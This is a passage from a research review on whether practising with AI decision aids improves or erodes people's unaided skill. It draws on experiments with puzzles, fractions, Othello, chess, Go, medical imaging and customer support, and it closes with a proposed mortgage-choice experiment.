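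Two features of the analysis weaken that conclusion. People chose how long to work before asking, so a larger solo share may reflect interest or patience that would have helped them learn anyway, and the researchers describe the link as an association. Solo share also added little to the model's predictions. The model's error in predicting later accuracy for people whose data had not been used to fit it was 0.893 when it assumed that everyone improved equally, 0.831 when it included starting ability and the number of requests, and 0.809 when solo share replaced the number of requests. Most of the reduction in error therefore came from including starting ability.

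### One position or three

An earlier experiment by the same group varied how much the AI revealed. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave 132 people the same kind of puzzle and let those with AI ask once per puzzle. One version of the AI revealed the position of one object, and the other revealed three. Six objects have 720 possible orders. Fixing one object leaves 120 orders and fixing three leaves six, so people using the second version had far less left to work out themselves.

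The amount of reasoning the AI replaced does not by itself explain its effect on learning. The three-object version replaced more reasoning than the one-object version, yet people who had it did better while they could use it and, on average, did as well afterwards as people who had never had AI. The one-object version did not improve scores while it was available, and later scores were lower than without AI (p = .08). It sometimes revealed a position that the clues had already given away. Wu and colleagues suggest that it interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

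The average for the three-object version combines different results for strong and weak starters. In the last phase, people who had started above the median scored 5.19 and the rest scored 2.63, a gap of 2.56 points. Without AI the scores were 4.82 and 3.36, a gap of 1.46. With the three-object version, the weaker starters asked for help on 37% of puzzles, against 22% for the stronger ones, and spent less of their time working alone. They were also somewhat more likely to say that they had found a strategy. This resembles the prediction of technology dominance theory that novices rely most on an aid and learn least from it. But the researchers tested each gap separately and report no test of whether one was larger than the other, and the groups were small because 43 people were split in two.

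The researchers also paired each AI user with a non-user who had started with similar accuracy and speed. The 24 heavy users, who asked the AI for help on more than 40% of puzzles, later placed 4.15 objects correctly and took 116 seconds, while their matches placed 4.99 and took 78 seconds. The 36 light users did about as well as their matches, or slightly better. The pairs were matched on only eight minutes of puzzles and may not have been equally motivated, so some of the heavy users' deficit may come from differences that existed before they used the AI.

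### Fractions and reading after the AI has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports a much larger set of experiments, which show both the harm and the difficulty of measuring it. People worked through problems with a chatbot in a sidebar. The chatbot already had each problem and, for fraction problems, the solution, so people could get an answer by typing a single word. The researchers then took the chatbot away and gave everyone three more problems. The control groups worked without AI throughout.

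| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in experiment 1 is probably too large. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But someone with the chatbot could pass this test without knowing any fractions. The researchers therefore excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%), which removed the weakest members of the control group but not those of the AI group.

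In experiment 2, the researchers gave everyone three easy problems before anyone had AI and based exclusions on the results. They excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group, and the gap shrank to 6 points (p = .019). The control group also got a sidebar with worked solutions, which disappeared before the test so that both groups lost some help. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the gap was 7 points (78% against 85%).

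A smaller flaw in both fraction experiments is that one of the three test problems had already appeared during practice. People in the control group had worked through it themselves and had seen the solution if they got it wrong. They may have remembered it better than people who had asked the chatbot, which would widen the gap without showing any difference in skill at fractions.

Experiment 3 used reading-test passages, with five practice questions and three test questions. The gap was 13 points (p = .007) and remained when the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size. Reading two short arguments and judging how one author would answer the other is closer to making a decision than arithmetic is, but the task still has one correct answer.

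Skipped problems, which the researchers counted as unsolved, make up about half of each gap. In experiment 1, people who had lost the AI skipped 9 percentage points more of the problems and got 8 points more of them wrong. Everyone received a fixed payment, so giving up didn't reduce their pay. The researchers suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. If so, part of the harm is that people become less willing to try. The researchers tested people immediately, so they couldn't measure how long the effect lasts.

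After experiment 2, people in the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved in the test | Change from the pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

Selection could explain much of the low score of people who asked for answers, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does harm while asking for hints does none. People who chose not to use the chatbot scored 12 points higher than the control group, even though both groups had practised under nearly the same conditions. The non-users were probably abler or more determined, in ways that three easy pretest problems didn't reveal. People who asked for answers may have differed in the opposite direction. The randomised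 6-point gap is the better estimate of the harm that access to the chatbot did.

Experiments in education point the same way. In a study of high-school mathematics, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), pupils with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades in practice but 17% lower grades in exams without AI, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). A version designed to guide pupils instead of giving answers avoided much of the harm. In programming, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that AI help can weaken people's understanding of code and their ability to find errors, though people who stayed mentally engaged kept learning. These results bear on decisions only by analogy. A pupil solving a mathematics problem has all the information she needs, and her skill lies in carrying out a known procedure, whereas someone choosing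 a mortgage has to decide what to look up and when she knows enough, and even a good choice can turn out badly.

### Asking for a move or thinking aloud

Board games are closer to this kind of decision, because a player must choose among moves whose consequences come later. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* examined what people wrote to an assistant while they played. In the main experiment, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with a chatbot they could consult, then played two similar endings alone. Othello players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The chatbot had access to the best next move. It acted as a coach but gave the move to anyone who asked.

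The researchers used AI models to label every message. Some messages asked for a solution ("what should I do now?"), and others contained the player's own thoughts about the position. The researchers then compared each player's share of each kind of message with the number of discs the player held at the end.

| Share of messages | Correlation with discs in the aided game | Correlation with discs in the unaided games |
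|---|---|---|
| Asking for a solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |

Players who behaved in the way associated with winning when they had the assistant were more likely to lose once it was gone. Players who did better in the aided game also tended to do worse in the unaided ones (a correlation of −0.31). An employer who judged people by their work with the assistant would therefore tend to prefer those who had learned less, at least in this game.

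One player's conversation suggests how thinking aloud might help. The player proposed a square because it would capture the most discs, and argued that White could not then take the corner. The assistant pointed out that White could capture along the diagonal, and the player realised that diagonals counted. The assistant could correct this misunderstanding because the player had explained the reasoning behind the move. This player later tied for the highest unaided score. Another player with the same score asked about general principles and never asked for a move. That player lost the aided game badly and complained that the assistant kept telling them to think about White's options.

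In an earlier study using the game Connect Four, successful players also asked for solutions, but 8.6% of their requests included some of their own reasoning, compared with 1.4% of the other players' requests. Asking for a move may therefore do little harm if the person has already thought about it.

The assistant usually gave players a solution when they asked for one, and more often replied with a hint or question when their messages included reasoning. The researchers confirmed this by rewriting real messages and sending them to the assistant again. Rewriting a message as a direct request made a direct answer more likely. However, when players offered some reasoning by naming a square and asking whether it was any good, the assistant often just told them the best move.

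The experiment with rewritten messages shows that wording changes the reply, but it doesn't show that wording changes what people learn. Players chose whether to think aloud, and those who did may have been more interested in the board. Accounting for players' skill before they had the assistant did not change the result, but the measures of skill were crude and hardly predicted how well people played even without AI.

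The comparison with the 100 people who never had an assistant has a similar weakness. Players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more discs per unaided game than this group, and the researchers interpret the difference as a gain over unaided play. But the group without AI also included people who would have thought aloud if they had had an assistant, so the researchers compared the most engaged players with a mixture of engaged and unengaged ones. Overall, people with the assistant held only 0.25 more discs than people without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

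### Twelve weeks in chess clubs

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, an October 2025 working paper by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, reports the strongest experiment on help on request. The experiment lasted 12 weeks and randomly assigned 216 chess club members to two groups. All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They earned $10 for taking part and could win bonuses of up to $150.

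*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' description of the platform, reports that students in both groups played against a computer opponent adjusted to their level. At important moments, the program signalled that the position contained a best move, without naming it. After they moved, the program either confirmed that they had found it or revealed it and explained why it mattered. One group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time, with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

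Both groups had a cognitive tutor, since they got feedback on their own attempts. The button also gave one group a decision aid, which let them skip the attempt. The trial therefore shows what happens when people who already have good feedback also get answers on request.

Students with the button improved by 30% and students without it by 64%. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, this one also tested people weeks after training ended. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the difference remained, which makes it hard to explain as a brief adjustment to losing the button.

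Students with the button increased their requests from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, reports that these students did better in training games at first, but that the students without the button had caught up by the end. One student said that using the button would not help against human opponents. When the researchers asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the students with the button chose no tips at all, the most popular answer.

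Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made the games less satisfying. They may have improved less because they played fewer games, because they learned less from each one, or both. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, 24% fewer games would have reduced the 64% gain to about 49%. The students gained only 30%, so by this rough calculation lost practice would explain less than half of the gap. Practice usually brings diminishing returns, in which case the missing games would explain even less.

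The rest of the gap fits the claim that the help replaced students' own reasoning. The researchers found that the losses came from requests about positions that were difficult for the student but within reach, while requests about very easy or very hard positions made little difference. Students learn little from searching for a move they would find at once or could never find, so they lose little by being shown it. The finding about difficulty is less secure than the main result because the students chose when to ask for help.

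More skilled players were no better protected than beginners, but those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial were harmed much less. Designers can't assume that experienced users will limit how often they ask for help, even when those users know the drawbacks and want to improve.

The paper also compares the participants with club members who did not take part. This report's only source on that comparison is *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, by the academic Glessmer (2026), which reports that both groups on the platform learned more than the non-participants. That suggests the button made training less effective but not worse than having no platform. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to go without the platform. Students who accept an invitation to 12 weeks of extra chess may be keener than those who don't, and participants also got reminders from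 their coaches, a chance of a bonus, quizzes and many more games. Any of these could explain their larger gains.

The trial shows that adding answers on request to good feedback can halve what people learn. But no group used the same platform without AI tips, so the trial can't show whether the warnings taught students more than ordinary games against the computer, or whether students with the button learned less than they would have by practising alone.

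### Learning more with less effort

Some experiments contradict the simple version of the claim. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, randomly assigned people to practise writing with or without an AI tool and tested their writing a day later. Those who had practised with AI improved more, despite putting in less effort. Practice with AI also helped more than personal feedback from experienced human editors. Other people who were asked to predict the results expected the opposite in both cases.

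A natural explanation is that the tool shows a writer a better version of what she was trying to say, and she learns from the example. The people who watched Consul and colleagues' demonstrations may have learned the same way. Effort alone is therefore a poor measure of learning, because people can work hard without finding out what a good answer looks like.

The cancer-diagnosis result in *Tool and Trainer?* is also favourable. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues as evidence that AI can improve performance without damaging skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. An 11-point gain raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%, so the yearly effect is small but could add up. The computer replaced the opponent, so players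 still had to find their own moves, and the rules barred them from using it in competition.

The idea that the helpful tools supported people's reasoning and the harmful ones replaced it can explain these results only if researchers can tell which tools did which before seeing who learned. The obvious measures give conflicting answers. Judged by effort, the AI replaced some of the writers' work, but they learned more. Judged by the amount of information given away, the three-object hints replaced more reasoning than the one-object hints, but did less harm on average.

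The results conflict partly because the comparison groups differ. Chess students without the button still saw the best move and the reason for it at important moments, but only after trying to find the move themselves. The button gave students who had it little extra information and let them skip the attempt. People who practise with no feedback have much more to gain from seeing an answer. This doesn't explain why the writers learned more from AI than from expert feedback.

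The content of the answer may matter too. A writer can reuse the structure or tone of a good example in her next piece. A chess player seldom sees the same position again, so she has to work out for herself what the revealed move has in common with the next one. The mortgage instructions are more like the writer's example, since "look up the long-term rates first" applies directly to the next mortgage. People may therefore learn more from them than from a button that names the best loan.

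## Evidence from weeks and years of use

The chess-club trial lasted twelve weeks, which is long for an experiment in this field, but people use decision aids at work for years. To study longer use, researchers mostly rely on ordinary records, such as tournament games and hospital files. Nobody assigned the people in these records to use AI or go without it, so other changes can look like effects of the aid.

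One of these is practice, since people improve with experience whether or not they have an aid. An aid can also reduce practice. A doctor who starts using AI on half of her patients examines only half as many without it as she did before.

The people in the records also change over time. Early users of a new tool are often younger or keener than their colleagues, and people who struggle may quit. If the weakest tenth of a team leaves, the team's average performance rises even if nobody has learned anything.

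The mix of patients a doctor examines without AI may also change. In an invented example, a doctor finds growths in 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones. Half of her patients are older, so she finds growths in 30% overall. Her hospital then gives most older patients the appointments with AI, and only a quarter of the patients she examines without it are older. Her unaided detection rate falls to 25%, although her skill hasn't changed.

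### Professional Go

Professional Go is less affected by these problems than most kinds of work, because players train with AI and compete without it. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, but in February 2017 an update to the program Leela gave everyone access to an opponent stronger than any human. Professionals now study with such programs, which show several good moves for any position, the chance of winning after each, and the moves likely to follow.

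Tournament rules forbid programs during matches, so every match tests players' unaided decisions. But players keep training with programs between matches, so their results don't show how long the benefit would last if they stopped.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves from 24,973 games that 1,241 professionals played between 2015 and 2019. They used Leela Zero, a later program, to find the best move in each position and compared it with the move the player made:

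move quality = average of (chance of winning after the player's move − chance of winning after the program's best move)

If the program's move would give a player a 52% chance of winning and her own move gives her 49%, her move scores −3. A player who always chose the program's move would score 0. The main analysis covers the first 30 moves of each game, 15 by each player.

Before Leela's release, professionals gave up an average of 2.47 percentage points in their chance of winning per move. Afterwards they gave up 0.756 points (30.5%) less. Choi and colleagues also fitted a model in which the improvement could grow over time. They estimated that in the first full quarter after the release, players were about 0.15 points better than the earlier trend predicted, and by the end of 2019 they were about 1.3 points better. One would expect a gradual rise if players were learning through study.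 Serious errors, which reduce the chance of winning by 10 points or more, fell by about a third.

The analysis scores players with Leela Zero, a program that professionals also trained with. A player who picked up its habits would score higher even if those habits were no better than her old ones. This is probably a small problem, because these programs are far stronger than the best humans. Games between people also suggest real improvement. Players under 27 won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019.

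### Which players gained

Choi and colleagues compared groups of players that had probably used the programs to different degrees, because every professional could use them after 2017 and there was no record of how much each player did. Younger players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, although there had been no such difference before the release. Players from China and South Korea improved more than players from Japan, where professionals had less exposure to the programs.

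If the older players also learned from the programs, these differences understate the benefit. They could overstate it if younger players learn faster from any kind of study, but then the younger players should also have been pulling ahead before 2017.

Players at every level improved. The gain was slightly larger among the bottom fifth of players (49.3%) than among the top tenth (44.8%). But even the weakest of these players are experts, so the result provides little evidence on whether novices learn least from an aid, as the theory of technology dominance predicts.

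*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, found that the gap between human and AI moves shrank only slightly once professionals could see how AlphaGo played. The gap shrank much more after open-source programs let them see the reasoning behind a move. Seeing the reasoning may have made the difference, but so may being able to enter their own games into a program at home and find their mistakes.

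In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player in 2020, described judging his errors by how far a move lowered his chance of winning. A program that marks a player's errors after a game acts as a cognitive tutor, not a decision aid. The improvement in Go is therefore better evidence for feedback on people's own decisions than for advice given while they decide.

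### Memorised openings or better judgment

Go players study opening moves, and a strong program is an excellent source of them. A player who memorised them would score highly for move quality without judging any position better.

Choi and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect this. Younger players' extra gain was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves of a game, but only 0.050 over the first 180. A player makes 15 of the first 30 moves and 90 of the first 180, so her extra gain totals about 3.0 points over her first 15 moves and 4.5 over all 90. That leaves 1.5 points for the other 75 moves, or 0.02 each, about a tenth of the gain per move in the opening. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to greater uncertainty in the opening, when the board is emptiest and players have the most moves to choose from and the most to learn from a program.

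Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested more directly whether memorisation explained players' improvement. They used a different program, KataGo, to score 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AI overtook human players. They then looked for the same rise in moves that a player could not easily have memorised.

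| Moves examined | Why memory should help less | Quality after AI overtook humans |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differed from KataGo's choice (about 60% of all moves) | The player did not copy the best move | Rose |
| Moves 21 to 50 | By move 21, 99% of games differed from every earlier game in the records | Rose |
| Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices | A memorised sequence no longer applied | Rose |

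Memory could still explain some of the results in each test. A move that KataGo would not choose may still come from a program, because programs show several good moves and different programs may recommend different ones. A board that is new as a whole can contain a familiar pattern in one corner. Players can also look up good replies to common mistakes at home. The tests make it unlikely that professionals were only reciting whole openings, and Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation can't be the full explanation. The tests can't distinguish a player who has learned many local patterns from one who has become better at judging unfamiliar positions.

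The quality of new moves is stronger evidence. For each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game. Before AI overtook human players, these new moves scored 0.61 points below other moves on average. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap shrank to about 0.09. Professionals also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. To check whether professionals had simply copied the new moves from programs, the researchers added 600,000 simulated AI moves to the records, as if programs had played them before 2016, and the result hardly changed.

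But professional play had begun to change before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension in games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the fates of many unsettled groups of stones depend on one another, so that one move can affect several parts of the board. It was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before.

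Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise in tension began at about the time of Crazy Stone, an early program much weaker than professionals. But Choi and colleagues found no improvement in move quality after a 2015 release of Crazy Stone, so something other than AI may have started the rise. Beginners create far more tension than professionals do, mostly through close fighting, so more tension doesn't mean better play. In the modern games, people's error rates rose as the fights accumulated, while tournament programs' error rates stayed low. Professionals seem to have learned to play more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as a program does.

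### Training against chess computers

Players used the chess computers of the 1970s and 1980s mainly as opponents. Western Europeans could buy them from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get one before 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this difference to estimate how much people learned from the computers, with data on about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000.

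Western players' ratings rose relative to Soviet players' ratings while only the Western players had computers, then the two groups converged again. Access raised ratings by about 11 points on average. This estimate is an average difference between players' annual ratings, so it doesn't accumulate from year to year, although *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes it as a gain of 11 points a year.

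The study compares regions because the researchers didn't know which players owned a computer. Many Western players probably never used one, which would make the estimate too low. Other differences between the regions could bias the estimate in either direction. For example, the Soviet Union was also opening up politically when its players got computers.

Some of the details are easier to explain by the computers than by politics. The benefit went mostly to players weaker than the strongest computer on sale that year. It was also larger in countries with fewer chess events, where people had fewer chances to practise against one another. Early computers were better opponents when they played Black, so people mostly practised as White, and their moves improved more in games as White. That difference in improvement could be due to chance.

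Players with access to computers were also worse at exploiting their opponents' blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka explain that a computer doesn't make careless mistakes the way a tired person does, so people who trained with one got little practice at exploiting such mistakes. They suggest that a training program might teach more if it occasionally blundered. A player's rating would not reveal this gap, because it combines everything that helps her win.

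### A month of judging news

Few researchers have tested the same people with and without AI over several weeks. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions held two weeks apart. In each session, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items alone. The chatbot tried to persuade anyone who was wrong. The researchers used only items it had classified correctly.

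The 67 people who completed the study were about 21 points more accurate after talking to the chatbot than before. But their unaided accuracy on the new items at the end of a session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline came from failing to recognise fake news.

This decline may reflect tiredness or boredom rather than the loss of a lasting skill, because the final items came at the end of a 40-minute session. The first items in each session are a better test of what people had retained, because about two weeks had passed since they last used the chatbot in the study. Accuracy on these was 3.4 points higher in week 2 than in week 0, and 6.8 points lower in week 4. Neither change was statistically significant (p = .49 and .127).

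Rani and colleagues had no group that judged news for a month without AI, so they can't tell how much people would have declined anyway. People might have put less effort into a repetitive task by the third session, and the items in the last session could have been harder. The study used only 49 items, and each person's score at the end of a session came from four new ones, so a few convincing fakes could have lowered the average considerably. Of the 105 people who began, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 more for failing attention checks. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the conversations built no lasting skill than that they damaged one.

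The conversations suggest that guiding questions might work better. When the chatbot asked such questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fakes while they had its help, and better on new fakes afterwards (correlations of −0.18 and 0.29). This resembles the pattern in Othello, where players who did well with an assistant tended to do worse without it. But the researchers tested many features of the conversations, and the correlation with later performance only just reached significance (p = .047), so it may be due to chance.

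### Doctors with and without AI

Randomised trials can separate what an aid teaches from the help it gives at the time. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at a Chinese hospital that trained 336 medical students to recognise lung cancer on chest scans. All heard a one-hour lecture, then watched a 25-minute recorded lesson about real patients. In one version of the lesson, the lecturer explained AI annotations that outlined the suspicious spot, gave its measurements and estimated the chance of cancer. Each student then judged 30 new scans, 15 of which showed cancer, with or without the AI's annotations.

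| Lesson | Correct out of 30, without AI | Correct out of 30, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| With AI annotations | 21.3 | 24.4 |

The annotated lesson helped students who then worked alone read about one more scan correctly. Having the AI during the test increased the number of correct scans by more than twice as much. The trial's main measure also counted confidence, adding up to 10 points for a correct answer and subtracting up to 10 for a wrong one. On that scale, the annotated lesson raised unaided scores from 77 to 98.

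On a test without AI, students who had seen the annotated lesson were more accurate overall than the others, but they missed slightly more cancers. They correctly cleared about 10.1 of the 15 harmless scans, compared with 8.5 for the others, and caught 11.2 of the 15 cancers, compared with 11.8.

The trial is good evidence that AI can improve teaching material, but the students did not practise making decisions with an aid and then make them without it. A lecturer explained every annotation to them, and users of a decision aid seldom get such explanations. The trial also tested beginners after less than half an hour of AI-supported teaching, so it can't show what happens to doctors who work with AI every day.

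*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks possible growths on the screen. The study measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the rate was 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

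The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors also could not save their easier patients for unaided examinations, because the date of an examination determined whether they used AI. But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. AI usually increases detection, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well.

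If AI did cause part of the drop, lost skill is only one possible reason. These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose skills built on that much experience. They might instead have grown used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully when there were none. Doctors could probably break that habit within days of working unaided, but would need more practice to regain lost skill. Following them through a longer period without AI could have separated these explanations, but the study did not do so.

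### When workplace software fails

An unplanned outage can show how people perform without an aid they are used to. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than before they got it. The gain was larger for agents who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

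Agents would also have become faster through ordinary experience, and those who followed the suggestions most closely may have been the keenest to improve. Speed is a limited measure of how well an agent decides what a customer needs. Still, if the agents had become dependent on the assistant, one would expect the opposite result. The kind of help may explain this, since an agent who has seen a good reply to a common complaint can use it again with the next customer, like the people who practised writing with AI.

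Evidence about long-term users in accounting is less encouraging. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, describe an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated part of their work. Their skills had declined, and neither they nor their managers had noticed. Technology dominance theory predicts this kind of loss, but a case study of one firm can't show how common it is, or how skilled the staff would have been without the software. Accountants who joined after the software arrived may never have learned the work, and in a test given today they would perform much like colleagues who had learned it and forgotten.

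## How to test for a lasting gain in unaided decisions

To measure how much skill the accountants had lost, their firm would need their scores from before they used the software, and scores from similar accountants who worked without it. Researchers running an experiment can collect both from the start.

### The learning gain

The quantity to measure is the change in unaided performance among people who practised with the aid, minus the change among people who practised the same decisions without it:

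learning gain = (later score − first score, aid group) − (later score − first score, practice group)

All four scores come from unaided decisions. In this invented example, two groups choose mortgages without help at three points in time. The table shows the percentage of choices in which each group picks the cheapest one.

| Group | Before practice | Right after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
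| Practised with the aid | 44 | 65 | 58 |
| Practised without it | 46 | 61 | 51 |

Right after practice, the learning gain is (65 − 44) − (61 − 46), or 6 points. Four weeks later it is (58 − 44) − (51 − 46), or 9 points. The gain grew because the aid group's score fell by 7 points, while the score of the group without the aid fell by 10. A researcher who followed only the aid group might have concluded that the benefit was fading.

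In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of comparison group as part of what a study measures. They reanalysed a study of AI conversations that corrected misconceptions about psychology, and found that the gap between groups could change over time because the comparison group's results had changed.

Trattner defines a similar quantity, the epistemic transfer effect, as the average later score after one kind of practice minus the average after another, for the same population, type of problem, delay and permitted tools. If researchers assign people to groups at random, the groups should start at about the same level, so both calculations estimate the same thing. Researchers have to specify the permitted tools because someone allowed to use a calculator or search the web is taking a different test from someone who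 is not.

### A model experiment

A test of learning could use Becker and colleagues' two tasks but remove the advice after practice. People would practise only the mortgage task, so the road trip task would be new to them when they were tested.

The mortgages need changing because, in the original, the loan whose rates fell over time was always the cheapest, so people could learn to recognise it by that pattern. In a revised version, every loan could be for £100,000, with borrowers paying only the interest until the end. All rates would be whole numbers from 0% to 3%, drawn at random so that no two loans share a long-term rate. One percentage point then costs £1,000 a year, or £25,000 over the last 25 years, while the largest possible difference over the first six years is £18,000 (3 points for six years). The loan with the lowest long-term rate is therefore always the cheapest. A long-term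 rate of 0% appears in three problems out of four, so people can also learn to stop looking once they find one. A small fee for each look-up gives them a reason to stop.

Researchers would assign people at random to four groups. Everyone would make the same ten practice choices between loans and see after each one which loan was cheapest.

| Group | During practice | What comparing it with the aid group shows |
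|---|---|---|
| Aid | The instructions stay on the screen | – |
| Practice alone | Neutral text takes the place of the instructions | Whether the aid adds anything to experience and the passing of time |
| Reading first | People read the instructions once, then practise without them | Whether having the instructions at every choice matters |
| Tutor feedback | After a poor look-up, people wait and see a better one | Whether people learn more from feedback on their own attempts |

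The reading group matters because Becker and colleagues had their aided participants read the advice before they began, so a gain in the aid group could come entirely from that reading. If the reading group does better than the aid group, the on-screen instructions have probably kept people from practising the strategy for themselves.

The tutor group also serves as a check on the experiment. Feedback of this kind has improved unaided planning before, so if the tutor group gains nothing either, the experiment is probably at fault. The practice may have been too short, or the problems so easy that everyone did well.

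Trattner's protocol also includes people who spend the practice time on something unrelated. He gives an example in which later accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after no practice. Practice with AI then raises accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no practice, but not at all compared with practice without AI. A study needs both comparisons to show this, but a fifth group costs money, and the practice-alone group matters more here.

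| Phase | What people do, without help | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest | Choose four mortgages | Mistaking earlier skill for learning |
| Immediate test, after the ten practice choices | Choose four new mortgages | Mistaking the aid's help for learning |
| Test four weeks later | Choose eight new mortgages | Mistaking a brief gain or a brief slump for a lasting one |
| New task that suits the strategy | Plan eight road trips | Mistaking a habit tied to one screen for a general strategy |
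| Task in which the strategy misleads | Choose eight mortgages for people who will repay after one year | Mistaking blind use of the strategy for good judgement |

In the last task, only the first-year rate matters. Someone who opens the long-term rates pays for useless information, and if she then picks the loan with the lowest long-term rate, she chooses correctly about a third of the time. Every problem in the experiment should state how long the borrower will keep the loan, so that this information isn't new when it starts to matter. The misleading task comes last because it could teach people to distrust a strategy they need for the other tests.

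For the road trips, the researchers would tell everyone the range of hotel prices in airport cities and elsewhere, but not where to look first. People who understand why long-term rates matter would then have enough information to see that airport hotels matter for the same reason. The researchers should not mention that the two tasks are related.

Immediate and delayed tests can favour different training methods. In *From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026), people learned chest compressions for resuscitation with visual and physical guidance. Those who had full guidance throughout training did slightly better on the first test than those whose guidance was gradually withdrawn (depth accuracy of 0.818 against 0.785). Thirty days later, the group with fading guidance was clearly ahead. The comparison involved only about 24 people and a physical skill, but a researcher who ran only the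 first test would have recommended the wrong training.

An immediate test is also extra practice, and it may help some groups more than others. Trattner suggests letting a random half of each group skip it. That half's later scores show the lasting effect of the original practice alone. People shouldn't see their results on any test, and researchers should report the first choice of each session separately, because it is the only one that earlier choices in that session can't have affected.

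Each person should see a different set of mortgages in each phase, and the researchers should rotate the order of the sets between people. Otherwise, an easy final set could make every group appear to have learned.

### Telling insight, habit and compliance apart

A person may still use the strategy after four weeks because she understands it, because she is used to it or because she thinks the researchers expect it. Researchers can't tell which reason applies from her choices alone, but the order in which she looks up information, her explanation of the strategy and the reasons she gives for following it can help.

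Researchers can reuse Becker and colleagues' score for far-sighted search, the share of early look-ups that go to long-term rates. Random clicking would score about 33%. If someone makes fewer than three look-ups, the score counts only those, so opening one long-term rate and stopping scores 100%. Researchers should therefore pair it with click agreement, the share of all a person's steps that match the strategy, which also takes account of when the person stops.

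Jain and colleagues' program goes further and infers a whole strategy from a series of clicks, but researchers would have to write a new list of strategies for mortgages. That may be worth the effort if many people search in ways that match neither the advice nor how they searched in the pretest.

To test understanding, researchers can adapt the kind of question Trattner uses for claims. They ask which change would make it sensible to start with the first-year rates, and offer four options:

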